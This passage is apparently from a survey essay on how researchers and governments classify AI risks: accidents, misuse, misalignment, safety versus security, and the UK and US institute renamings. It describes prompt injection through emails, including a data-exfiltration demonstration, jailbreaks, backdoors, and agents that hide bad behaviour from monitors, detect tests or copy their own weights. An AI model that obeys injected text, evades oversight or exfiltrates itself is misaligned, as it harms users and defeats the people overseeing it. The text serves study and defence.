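Another reader, Olivier Coutu, noted that road safety specialists have been dropping "accident" because it suggests that nobody is at fault. The NTSB's vice chairman had rejected the word for a similar reason after the Uber crash. Shah also conceded that it can imply blamelessness outside product deployment. Both sides are describing how people actually use the word, and a writer can settle the matter by defining it.

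The word "accident" is hard to replace. One reader proposed "gross negligence" or "recklessness". Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, replied that researchers who don't feel reckless would conclude that the warning was meant for other people. Bensinger preferred a term that focuses on the AI system rather than the developer's state of mind. Bensinger's main objection to "accident" was that it sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

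Bensinger thought the useful distinction was between very bad outcomes that the developers intended and ones they didn't. If someone tried to become a dictator with the help of an AI system but lost control of it, Bensinger would count the result as an accident, because a person's goals for a system hardly matter once they can't steer it.

Byrnes wanted a term for unintended catastrophes for practical reasons. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. When researchers describe an AGI killing everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on, Byrnes found that newcomers tend to assume those people wanted it to happen. Newcomers make this mistake even after repeated explanations, because the unintended version sounds like science fiction. Byrnes thought the confusion would get worse without a term for it.

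Krueger made his best point by asking Bensinger whether "intended" means that the developers sought the outcome, or only that they knew or could have predicted it. In Krueger's view, "A known side-effect is not an accident." Suppose the maker of the delivery vans calculates that its fleet of 1,000 will hit a cyclist about every two and a half days, and launches the fleet anyway. The managers know that collisions will happen but do not want them. If knowing were enough to make harm intentional, every carmaker would intend the injuries its cars cause, and "intended" would no longer separate carmakers from murderers. But if harm is intentional only when someone seeks it, the managers fall into the same category as a maker that did not know its vans would hit anyone.

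Foresight is best treated as a separate question. The collisions are accidents because nobody sought them and the vans did not behave as their designers wanted. Whether the managers foresaw them determines how much blame they deserve. Most of Krueger's objection is therefore about the word "accident", but it also reveals a gap in any classification that has only two categories. Krueger explained in a later note that the main target was the opposition between "accident" and "misuse", and Byrnes agreed that the two terms do not cover everything. Byrnes gave the example of a war in which each side's AGI fights as ordered and humanity dies in the crossfire.

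Critics of the category also disagree with one another about blame. Krueger wanted language that holds developers responsible. The last of Dobbe's seven lessons from Leveson is "Blame is the enemy of safety", because people who fear punishment hide information that investigators need. Yet in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to an international report on AI safety, Dobbe (2025) objected to describing the results of foreseeable malfunctions as "unintended harms", which is close to Krueger's position. Holding developers responsible is compatible with getting information from them if one body investigates what happened and another decides who should answer for it, as is already the case with NTSB investigations.

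### Harm that somebody accepts as a price

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts had raised a deeper difficulty in *Misalignment and misuse* (2020), which began with three common definitions. In misuse, the people involved wanted the bad outcome. In misalignment, the AI system wanted it and its creators did not. In an accident, nobody in power wanted it, but it happened through error.

Grace then imagined Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. His company will thrive if he buys it, and he will struggle otherwise. But such systems slowly gather resources and influence, and aim only for the nominal success of certain businesses. Bob suspects that within a few hundred years they will control everything and leave the future worthless. He buys one anyway, much as firms buy petrol vehicles while believing climate change will be a catastrophe.

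All three definitions seem to fit. Bob knowingly chose the outcome, which sounds like misuse. The values that prevail belong to the AI systems, which is misalignment. And the result may have been a mistake by the developers or legislators who left such a decision to people like Bob. Grace concluded that outcomes come from many choices together, so it may make no sense to trace them to one party's values. She thought an economy could naturally destroy the future in this way, and did not regard Bob as an odd exception.

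The case is easier to understand if we distinguish seeking a harm from foreseeing it. Bob does not seek the worthless future, because he would happily take the thriving company without it. If the developers meant to sell useful advice and did not want their systems to take over, the takeover is an accident. It is also a case of structural risk, because each customer gains from buying and one customer's refusal would change almost nothing. Grace's example therefore refutes any scheme that allows only one label per event, but it does not refute the accident category.

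Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, described a grey area between accident and misuse that is a more serious problem for the accident category. In Dai's example, an AI system produces moral arguments that are wrong but psychologically convincing. A person believes them and orders an AI system to do something terrible, which it does. The person wants the outcome, but only because of the bad arguments, which the designers didn't intend the system to produce.

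In Dai's case, somebody wanted the harm and the system did not behave as its designers intended. The two questions that sorted the delivery-van cases have the same answers when an attacker alters what the van's sensors register, but nobody attacked anything in Dai's case. The questions work only if people's wishes exist before the system acts, and here the system created the wish. An investigator could divide the case into an accident (the misleading argument) followed by misuse (the order), but the harm depends on the link between them.

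Dai also noted that technical work may help prevent even purely intentional harm. For instance, a developer might train a system to refuse harmful orders. So a harm's category does not by itself determine whether engineers can help prevent it.

### A wider research field

Others thought that accident prevention was too narrow a subject for a research field. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) offered a revised and longer list of problems with five years of hindsight. It defined the field, without mentioning accidents, as machine learning (ML) research that makes the adoption of the technology more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare but extreme events.

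*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) lists four problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Alignment means giving a system objectives that match human values and getting it to pursue them safely, so it covers much of the list in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). The other three mix accidents with deliberate harm. Robustness covers both once-in-a-century events and attacks, because a system that can withstand an attacker's worst input may also cope better with rare events. Monitoring includes detectors for unusual activity, which can warn an operator of a developing fault and also reveal a new kind of misuse. It also includes the search for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training and can trigger later.

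Systemic safety uses machine learning to make an AI system's surroundings safer. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed tools that find flaws in ordinary software, since an attacker who controls that software may control the AI system running on it. They also proposed forecasting tools for political and military leaders. They observed that nuclear weapons worked reliably during the Cold War but still came close to causing disaster because of misunderstandings and political turmoil.

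This programme answers the complaint about narrowness without disputing what an accident is. The same detector can catch both faults and criminals, even though the two differ. But it does not fully answer Raji and Dobbe, because the programme covers only technical research. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged the limits of technical solutions and called policy work integral to safe deployment. They kept to technical problems because they expected most of their readers to be technical researchers.

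Kroll and colleagues list the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues among works that wrongly treat AI as so new that traditional ideas of safety will not apply. This is a little unfair, because Hendrycks and colleagues wrote only that researchers could not rely exclusively on older practices, and they looked to high-reliability organisations as a model for operating future systems. They did expect safety methods for ordinary software to transfer badly to learned systems, as methods for machinery had transferred badly to software. The dispute is about how much of the older discipline applies to AI, and the difficulties that Salay and Czarnecki found with the car industry's software standard suggest that this varies by method.

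### Sorting catastrophes by cause

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorted the largest dangers by cause. Malicious use has an intentional cause, and a race between companies or armies has an environmental or structural one. "Organizational risks", such as a laboratory leaking a dangerous model or ignoring its staff's warnings, have an accidental cause. "Rogue AIs" have an internal cause, since the danger comes from the system's own goals.

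"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" (2023) uses "accidental" in almost the reverse of its 2016 sense. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) had placed faulty objectives at the centre of accident research and left organisations out. The 2023 paper places organisations at the centre and classes faulty objectives under rogue AIs. In one of its examples of an accident, OpenAI researchers mistakenly reversed the sign of a reward while tidying code. Training then pushed the model away from helpful answers, and by morning it was producing hateful and sexually explicit text. This accident had an organisational cause, but it produced a system with exactly the wrong objective. Counts of "accidents" under the two schemes therefore cover different things.

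Hendrycks and colleagues kept accidents separate from races because they thought disasters happen even when nobody is competing. One of their main examples is a 1979 anthrax outbreak that came from a poorly maintained Soviet military laboratory and killed at least 66 people. The other, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, is weaker because they partly blame a culture that put the pace of launches ahead of safety. The race with the Soviet Union had largely faded by then, so an organisation can evidently create such pressure without a rival.

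### Sorting catastrophes by who is accountable

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) instead classified harm to whole societies by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology, stopping once an answer determined the type of harm.

| Question, in order | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one group mainly accountable for the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
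| Did the creators expect a major effect on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected |
| Did they intend harm? | Type 4: wilful indifference |
| Were they acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponisation (if yes, type 6: state weaponisation) |

The questions cover every possible case because each has only two answers. Critch and Russell admitted that this proves little, since sorting disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case without being useful. They wanted a scheme that shows where to look for new risks and what might prevent them.

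Their fourth type fills the gap that Krueger found. In one story, a company releases an assistant that helps people write emails. The assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them anxious about other people, and after some years much of the population has become distrustful. The company did not know this was happening, so the harm is type 3. In another, a company's automated tests show that it gains users by causing problems that only its own tools can solve. Employees object, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. The software learned to do something similar in both stories, but the second harm is type 4 because the company was warned and did not stop it.

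The first type covers cases that may have no single designer whose intention could be checked. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the value of US shares within minutes, before people intervened. Each program might have behaved as its owner wished. Krueger had made the same objection to Byrnes, whose definition assumed that some identifiable team runs "the AGI code". The objection does limit the accident category, which requires designers who intended something.

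Later classifications have kept indifference separate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and discusses accidents and indifference in another chapter, along with competition between developers.

Knowing who is accountable is a poor guide to what needs fixing, however. Suppose a van maker puts huge numbers of vans on a country's roads after its own engineers have warned in writing that the driving software fails to recognise cargo bikes correctly. Critch and Russell's questions would classify this as wilful indifference. They would give the same answer if the software worked perfectly and the engineers had warned instead that so many vans would crowd cyclists off the kerb. Training the software on more images of cargo bikes would address the first problem, but no improvement in its image recognition would help with the second. To tell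 these cases apart, someone still has to ask whether the vans behaved as their designers intended.

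## Safety against accidents and security against attackers, 2024 to 2026

The critics of the accident category argued mostly about blame. Engineers separate accidents from attacks for the more practical reason that attackers, unlike random faults, adapt to defences. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, point out that older industries divide their work in this way. In aviation, safety covers technical standards and operating procedures, while security covers passenger screening and locked cockpit doors, and the two need different experts and rules.

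Suppose a certain road marking in a certain light makes the delivery van speed up, and this combination occurs by chance on one trip in a million. A fleet of 1,000 vans making 10 trips a day would encounter it about once every 100 days. An attacker who discovers the fault can paint the marking on a busy road and trigger it whenever the light is right. Past records are therefore much less useful for predicting attacks than for predicting accidents.

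Qi and colleagues express the difference mathematically. Researchers who work on accidents usually try to minimise the average loss over the conditions a system is likely to meet, while those who work on security try to minimise the largest loss an adversary could cause.

These aims can favour different designs. Suppose program A misreads 1 per cent of ordinary road signs and every sign an attacker has altered, while program B misreads 3 per cent of ordinary signs and 20 per cent of altered ones. If nobody alters signs, A is better. If attackers alter 5 per cent, A misreads 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95 per cent of all signs, and B misreads 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 20 = 3.85 per cent. The programs tie when attackers alter about 2.4 per cent of signs. But the van's maker can't treat that share as fixed, because attackers who learn that A is easy to fool have more reason to alter signs.

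### The checksum and the forger

Lin and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a message that Alice sends to Bob. She guards against noise on the line by adding a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. Bob computes the checksum of the message he receives and compares it with the one Alice sent.

In a simplified version, the message is a speed limit of 30 and the rule is to add the digits, which gives 3. If noise turns the 30 into 80, Bob computes 8, sees that it does not match the 3, and rejects the message. But a forger, Eve, can change the 30 to 80 and the 3 to 8, so Bob's check succeeds and he accepts the wrong limit.

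A message authentication code prevents this because computing the code requires a secret key that only Alice and Bob know. Suppose the key is the pair 41 and 17. Alice multiplies the message by 41, adds 17, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. For a limit of 30, she gets 41 × 30 + 17 = 1,247, which leaves a remainder of 83. If noise turns the 30 into 80, Bob computes 41 × 80 + 17 = 3,297, which leaves 96 instead of 83, so he rejects the message.

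Eve would have to send 96 along with her 80. She doesn't have the key, so all 97 possible remainders are equally likely to her, and her chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 97. This holds if Alice picks the key at random and uses it only once. Real codes are long enough that a guess is almost certain to fail.

The keyed code detects both noise and forgery, but it doesn't prevent every accident. If Alice types 80 by mistake, Bob will receive a wrong instruction with a valid code, whichever code they use. In AI, a defence against attackers can also make ordinary errors more common. Lin and colleagues note that training a model heavily on attacks may reduce its accuracy on normal inputs.

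### How attacks and accidents lead to each other

Lin and colleagues define AI safety as the property of an AI system that avoids unintended harm to "individuals, environments, or institutions", even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. A secure system keeps information confidential, resists tampering and stays available when needed. A security problem involves something worth protecting, an adversary who wants to harm or exploit it, and a weakness that lets them do so.

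Qi and colleagues define safety as protecting the outside world from the system, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. Their approach usually agrees with that of Lin and colleagues, but neither has a suitable category for an operator who deliberately drives the van at a cyclist. Qi and colleagues would call this a safety matter, because the van harms someone outside it. Lin and colleagues list intentional misuse under security, although nobody has attacked the van's data, algorithms or operations. Treating misuse as a separate category avoids this problem.

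Lin and colleagues also describe how failures of one kind cause failures of the other. But in their hijacked car example, the crash is not an accident if the hijacker intended it. A better example would be a thief who jams a van's location signal to hide a stolen parcel. The van loses its way and hits someone on a cycle path, which the thief did not intend.

A flaw that would cause occasional accidents can also attract attackers. For instance, propagandists can exploit a model's predictable bias to spread disinformation. Fixing the flaw may create a new weakness for attackers to find.

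Attackers can exploit safety equipment. Suppose a van maker adds a radio command that stops any of its vans in an emergency. If the command has no authentication code, thieves can use it to stop vans and steal their cargo.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack on a language model through the text it reads. An agent that handles email receives both its user's instructions and the emails as text, and it may mistake a sentence in an email for an instruction. An outsider can exploit this by emailing an instruction to forward the user's invoices. Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration against Amazon's Q, an assistant for businesses. Planted text made the assistant produce a link that would send the user's chat history to an attacker's server if the user clicked it.

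This is an AI security problem under the two questions used to sort the delivery-van cases, because somebody wanted the harm and the assistant did not behave as its designers intended. Lin and colleagues also call prompt injection an attack, but they attribute part of the weakness to a safety problem, since a model that relies too readily on its input is easier to manipulate.

The same weakness can cause harm without an attacker. Suppose a manager emails a whole team "delete last year's drafts" but means only one person. An agent reading the email for another team member deletes that person's only copies. Nobody wanted the loss, so it is an accident. "Accident" and "attack" therefore describe events rather than flaws, since the same flaw in an agent can lead to either.

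Training the agent to take orders only from its user might prevent both accidents and attacks, but the developer needs different evidence for each. For accidents, it could measure how often the agent obeys stray instructions in a large sample of ordinary email. An attacker, however, can keep rewriting a message until it works. If each new version independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 versions succeeds is 95 per cent (1 − 0.99^300).

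### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers disagree about whether these inputs belong to safety or security. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues distinguished attacks on AI systems from accidents in a footnote. Hendrycks and colleagues included resistance to adversarial examples in their 2021 list of safety problems, but Qi and colleagues list adversarial examples under security.

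American research funding has followed the same division. The National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excluded work on defending them against attackers. A separate programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded such defences.

Researchers judge a defence differently depending on whether they treat the problem as one of safety or security. In security research, a single attack that gets around a defence largely discredits it. But Qi and colleagues cite image-recognition research in which a defence that attackers could bypass still made models substantially better at handling ordinary distortions. A van maker that consulted only security researchers might therefore reject a defence that would help its software handle rain on the camera.

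It is also not always clear who counts as an attacker. Some people feed a system hostile input out of curiosity or for fun, as some did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016.

The result of a test can depend on how hard the tester tries to make the system fail. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) illustrates this with published results for an early, long-superseded version of GPT-4. The test placed email addresses in the text given to the model and measured how often the model revealed them. It revealed none when the text contained no example of such a disclosure, 51 per cent after one example, and 84 per cent after three. The average of 45 per cent overstates the risk from a plain request and understates the risk from a determined attacker.

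### The case for managing both together

Qi and colleagues argue that anyone managing AI risk should explicitly include both safety and security, whatever definitions they prefer. Otherwise, researchers might call for "AI safety" rules meant to cover attacks, and officials who define safety more narrowly might leave attacks out.

Medical devices provide a precedent. US rules already required manufacturers to manage risk, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022.

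Qi and colleagues see a similar imbalance in AI developers' own documents. In one 2023 technical report on a language model, they found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, none of them in a discussion of AI security. Word counts are crude evidence, but the difference is large.

People in the two fields also notice different problems. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Some critics consider jailbreaks unimportant because the bomb-making advice they produce is naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues reply that a broken safeguard is a security failure in itself, and that the same weakness will matter more as models become more capable. Conversely, someone who thinks only about determined attackers may reject an easy measure that prevents many accidents.

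The law may also treat the two kinds of failure differently. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US company with no safeguards could be liable when its model fails and causes harm. If the company followed best practice and a user deliberately bypassed its safeguards, a court might decide that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm. They stress that this area of law is unsettled.

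Chinese and Russian each use a single word for safety and security, which can cause trouble in international negotiations. The distinction between the two mattered in talks about nuclear weapons because the United States could often share techniques for preventing accidents, but sharing its security techniques might have revealed weak points in its own systems.

These examples support naming both goals and checking that someone is responsible for each. They are weaker evidence for merging the two kinds of work, because Qi and colleagues do not compare joint teams with separate ones.

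### Ngo's "misaligned coalition"

Richard Ngo, who had studied the question at OpenAI, went further in his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* and suggested abandoning the distinction between misuse and misalignment. The distinction made sense when AI systems were tools, but misusing an agent mostly means telling it to do something harmful by itself. After that first instruction, it may behave just like an agent that chose the harmful goal on its own.

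Ngo also argued that much of the technical work is the same.

| Work against misalignment | Similar work against misuse |
|---|---|
| Monitor what the AI system does | Monitor what its users do with it |
| Find out whether a system that behaves well will switch to a different goal | Find out whether an attacker has planted a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off |
| Stop AI systems from passing each other hidden messages that cause harm | Stop people from jailbreaking a system |

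In each row, the same research could help with both problems. For example, a system with a planted behaviour and a system hiding its goals may both act normally until an unusual input changes what they do.

Ngo thought that, for governments, the more important question was which people or organisations were involved. If terrorists are the main danger in biological weapons, releasing powerful models openly looks reckless. If the main danger is a state that will have such models anyway, open release might help everyone else defend themselves. Similarly, a misaligned system on one remote server poses a very different threat from one that an army has deployed widely.

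Ngo's replacement is the "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AI systems that tries to seize power illegitimately. It could be a terrorist group or a law-breaking company. Ngo thinks it is usually unnecessary to know whether the people or the AI systems are in charge. Ngo also hoped the term would unite people who fear powerful AI in the hands of small groups and people who fear its concentration in large institutions.

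The best reply is that accidents and attacks still have different causes, and that a government might deter different people in each case. Suppose a company's agents start copying themselves to outside servers and moving money. The first response is to cut off their access and freeze the accounts, whether or not someone ordered it. If investigators then discover that an employee did, prosecuting the employee may discourage others, and tighter access controls may stop them. If nobody ordered it, there is no one to prosecute for giving the order, and every other customer's copy of the model may have the same fault, so the developer would have to withdraw or retrain the model.

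The proposal also does not address most accidents, because they don't involve an attempt to seize power. When a van mistakes a cargo bike for a trailer, for example, neither the van nor its maker is seeking power. Ngo's idea is therefore most useful for detecting and containing powerful agents in the first hours of an emergency, when nobody yet knows who gave the orders, and less useful for preventing later emergencies.

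### The UK and US institutes change their names

In 2025 the British and American governments removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, announced on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. Kyle nevertheless said its work "won't change".

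"Security" here meant national security and protection from crime. Most of the examples were of misuse, not attacks on AI systems. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* interpreted the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and national security uses of AI.

Accident risk remained part of the institute's remit. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from malicious people, and that the country must not ignore them. He also assigned work on bias to other programmes in his department.

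By late 2026 the British government was treating loss of control as a security problem. After that year's break-ins by AI agents, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) set out plans to consider this risk when strengthening a cybersecurity bill and to find ways to report near misses. The institute was evaluating the latest models and working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving agents. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), it also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

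Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. But they point out that it has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it depends on developers' goodwill. The change of name did not give it that power.

The American change went further. On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also told the centre to compare American systems with those of adversaries,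 look for backdoors in foreign systems, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, but it did not mention accidents.

The testing continued under the new name. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations and new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre had renegotiated its earlier agreements to match its new instructions. Developers often gave it models with weakened safeguards or none. Evaluators can use these to learn what a model could do for a malicious user, but they learn less about what accidents the released version might cause.

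By October the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test that the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI. The test has 600 questions on chemistry, a subject the government chose, and each question could serve good or harmful ends. Scale tried the test on about 30 leading models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised a possible harmful use.

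The centre's position had meanwhile become precarious. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent director, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. It had also stopped publishing its research, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its evaluation work still concerns accidents.

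## How laboratories, governments and researchers divide the work, 2025 and 2026

Two recent schemes for sorting AI risks have no heading called "accidents". The International AI Safety Report, written for governments, puts most unintended harm under "malfunctions", while the AI developer Google DeepMind divides it into "mistakes" and "misalignment". The choice of headings has practical effects because both schemes explicitly leave some risks for others to address.

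### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise Bengio and colleagues on the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task.

The malicious uses that Bengio and colleagues list are fraud, blackmail and other crimes, the manipulation of people's beliefs, cyberattacks, and help with biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include reliability failures, such as invented facts, faulty code and misleading advice. They also include loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of highly capable AI. The 2026 edition discusses two, the effects on jobs and on people's ability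 to make their own decisions.

This idea of systemic risk is narrower than structural risk. It covers AI's effects on society, such as reduced demand for early-career writers, but not the competition that might lead a van maker to shorten its winter tests. Bengio and colleagues discuss this competitive pressure as an obstacle to managing risk in general. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, which could include a biological attack.

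Some remedies address only one category of risk. Developers can make systems more reliable by training them on difficult inputs, letting them look up facts in a database, or testing agents in a closed environment before releasing them more widely. None of these methods can yet ensure the reliability that critical uses require. Several developers added safeguards against biological and chemical misuse to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. Broader measures include reporting incidents, layering safeguards, and strengthening critical infrastructure so that society can absorb a failure.

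The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable systems and are the least understood by scientists. They expect other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, to deal with the rest.

A count of malfunctions, as Bengio and colleagues use the term, would include more than accidents. Under malfunctions, they discuss the possibility that people lose control of an AI system because somebody instructed it to escape, although the system would then be doing as it was told. Their discussion of reliability also mentions tests for agent hijacking, in which an outsider takes over an agent. In the terms used for the delivery van, the escape would be misuse and the hijacking would be a matter of AI security.

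### Google DeepMind's four areas

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts risks into areas mainly by who, if anyone, has bad intent, so that each area contains risks that similar measures could reduce. Its lead author, Rohin Shah, had defended the word "accident" against Krueger two years earlier, but the paper doesn't use it as a heading.

| Area | What happens | Main remedies | Within the paper's scope? |
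|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes | Protect the model from theft, restrict access, train it to refuse, monitor users | Yes |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | Better oversight during training, then monitoring and limited access in case training fails | Yes |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | Testing, more capable systems, automatic checks on actions, gradual release | No |
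| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems interact harmfully, and changing one of them would not have prevented it | New norms and institutions | No |

For misuse, DeepMind first tests whether a model has a dangerous ability. A model without the ability needs no safeguard against that kind of misuse. If the model has it, the developer adds safeguards, and a "red team" then tries to get past them as an attacker would. Real attackers may try much harder than the red team can, so the developer gives the team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

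The first of two lines of defence against misalignment is to try to train a model that does what its developers want. Developers must judge the model's work accurately to do this, so they use AI systems to help when the work is too difficult for a person to judge unaided. This continues the research on scalable oversight that Amodei and colleagues called for in 2016.

In the other line of defence, the developer assumes that the training failed, treats the model as an untrusted insider and limits what it can access. Shah and colleagues warn against using the monitor's alarms to train the model, because the model may learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

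Shah and colleagues left structural risks out because each tends to need its own approach, and often new institutions that a developer cannot create. They left mistakes out because the paper covers only damage severe enough to "significantly harm humanity", and ordinary safety engineering has already made human mistakes extremely unlikely to cause harm on that scale. They expect the same practices to work about as well on the mistakes of AI systems. They acknowledge that the record looks good partly because they set such a high threshold for harm.

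This argument has two difficulties. First, ordinary safety engineering does not transfer easily to learned systems, as Salay and Czarnecki found when they tried to apply the car industry's software standard. Second, copies of a model can all make the same mistake at once. As an example of a mistake, Shah and colleagues describe an AI agent that overloads a power line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

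Suppose 100 control rooms each have a 1 per cent chance of making such an error in a heatwave. If human operators err independently, the chance that ten or more rooms fail together is less than one in ten million. If every room runs the same model, and the same conditions cause every copy to err, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 fail. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, but only the second could easily black out a country. Shah and colleagues do list a remedy that would help, keeping AI systems out of situations where the stakes are extreme.

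They also say that their four areas are "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and do not cover everything. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights to an outside computer. They would apply the remedies for both misuse and misalignment to such a case.

### How accidents became mistakes and misalignment

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues asked only whether a system had departed harmfully from what its designer intended. Shah and colleagues also ask whether the system knew its developers would object, which matters for testing. Developers have a fair chance of finding a fault such as misreading cargo bikes, because the system will probably misread them on a test track too. But a system that knows its developers would object to an action may avoid it whenever they seem to be watching.

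But it is often hard to say what an AI system knows. Shah and colleagues use the word very broadly, to include a bias that works like an instinct and even a model's honest belief, learned in training, that some harmful action is good. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the old place. In everyday language this was a mistake, but Bengio and colleagues present it as an example of how misalignment arises. It might also count as misalignment under Shah and colleagues' broad use of "know".

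Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish accidents from misalignment differently in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to develop like electricity or the internet, slowly enough for people to keep control of it. In their account, a system is misaligned, regardless of whether it knew anything, when it works as its developers designed it or as its user commanded but the design or command did not express what these people wanted.

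The three approaches can give different answers about the same event.

| Event | Amodei and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A van misreads a cargo bike and hits it | Accident | Mistake | Accident |
| A van hits a cyclist because its score left out overtaking distance | Accident | Depends on what the van's software knew | Misalignment |

Narayanan and Kapoor move harm from a wrong objective function out of the accident category and into misalignment. One of their examples is OpenAI's boat-racing agent, which circled to collect points instead of finishing the race.

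Narayanan and Kapoor give the main responsibility for preventing accidents to the organisations that develop and deploy AI systems. They think the market will often provide enough incentive, and they want regulation where it does not. Their evidence comes from four self-driving car companies (Waymo, Cruise, Uber and Tesla). Waymo had a reputation for caution and did well, while Cruise and Uber had worse safety records and left the business, partly, they believe, because of poor safety. Four companies are a small sample, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the market worked much less well for social media, where it is hard to trace an injury to a product. Injuries from a chatbot's advice also seem harder to trace than injuries from a car crash.

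They treat catastrophic misalignment differently, as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. They think the main defences against misalignment are outside the AI system, for example in better cybersecurity, and are largely the same as the defences against misuse.

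Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system that takes instructions dangerously literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with major ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owners would shut it down. This argument is persuasive if a system behaves the same way in every job, but weaker if it can tell when people are testing it, which Bengio and colleagues report models have become more likely to do. Narayanan and Kapoor also considered deception, and regard it as an engineering problem in which developers have an advantage because they can examine the system's internal workings.

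The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea of setting aside a class of "speculative" risks as low priority. In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many people who find their framework useful for economics are unconvinced by their views on safety.

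Researchers also use the word "malfunctions" for different sets of risks. *Alignment is not all you need* describes a common way of dividing the subject, in which malfunctions mostly disappear as AI systems become more competent, existing measures can deal with most misuse, and nobody is sure how to solve misalignment. Malfunctions in this sense are roughly what Shah and colleagues call mistakes. Bengio and colleagues also count loss of control as a malfunction, and nobody expects that to disappear merely because systems become more capable.

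### Counting risks by cause

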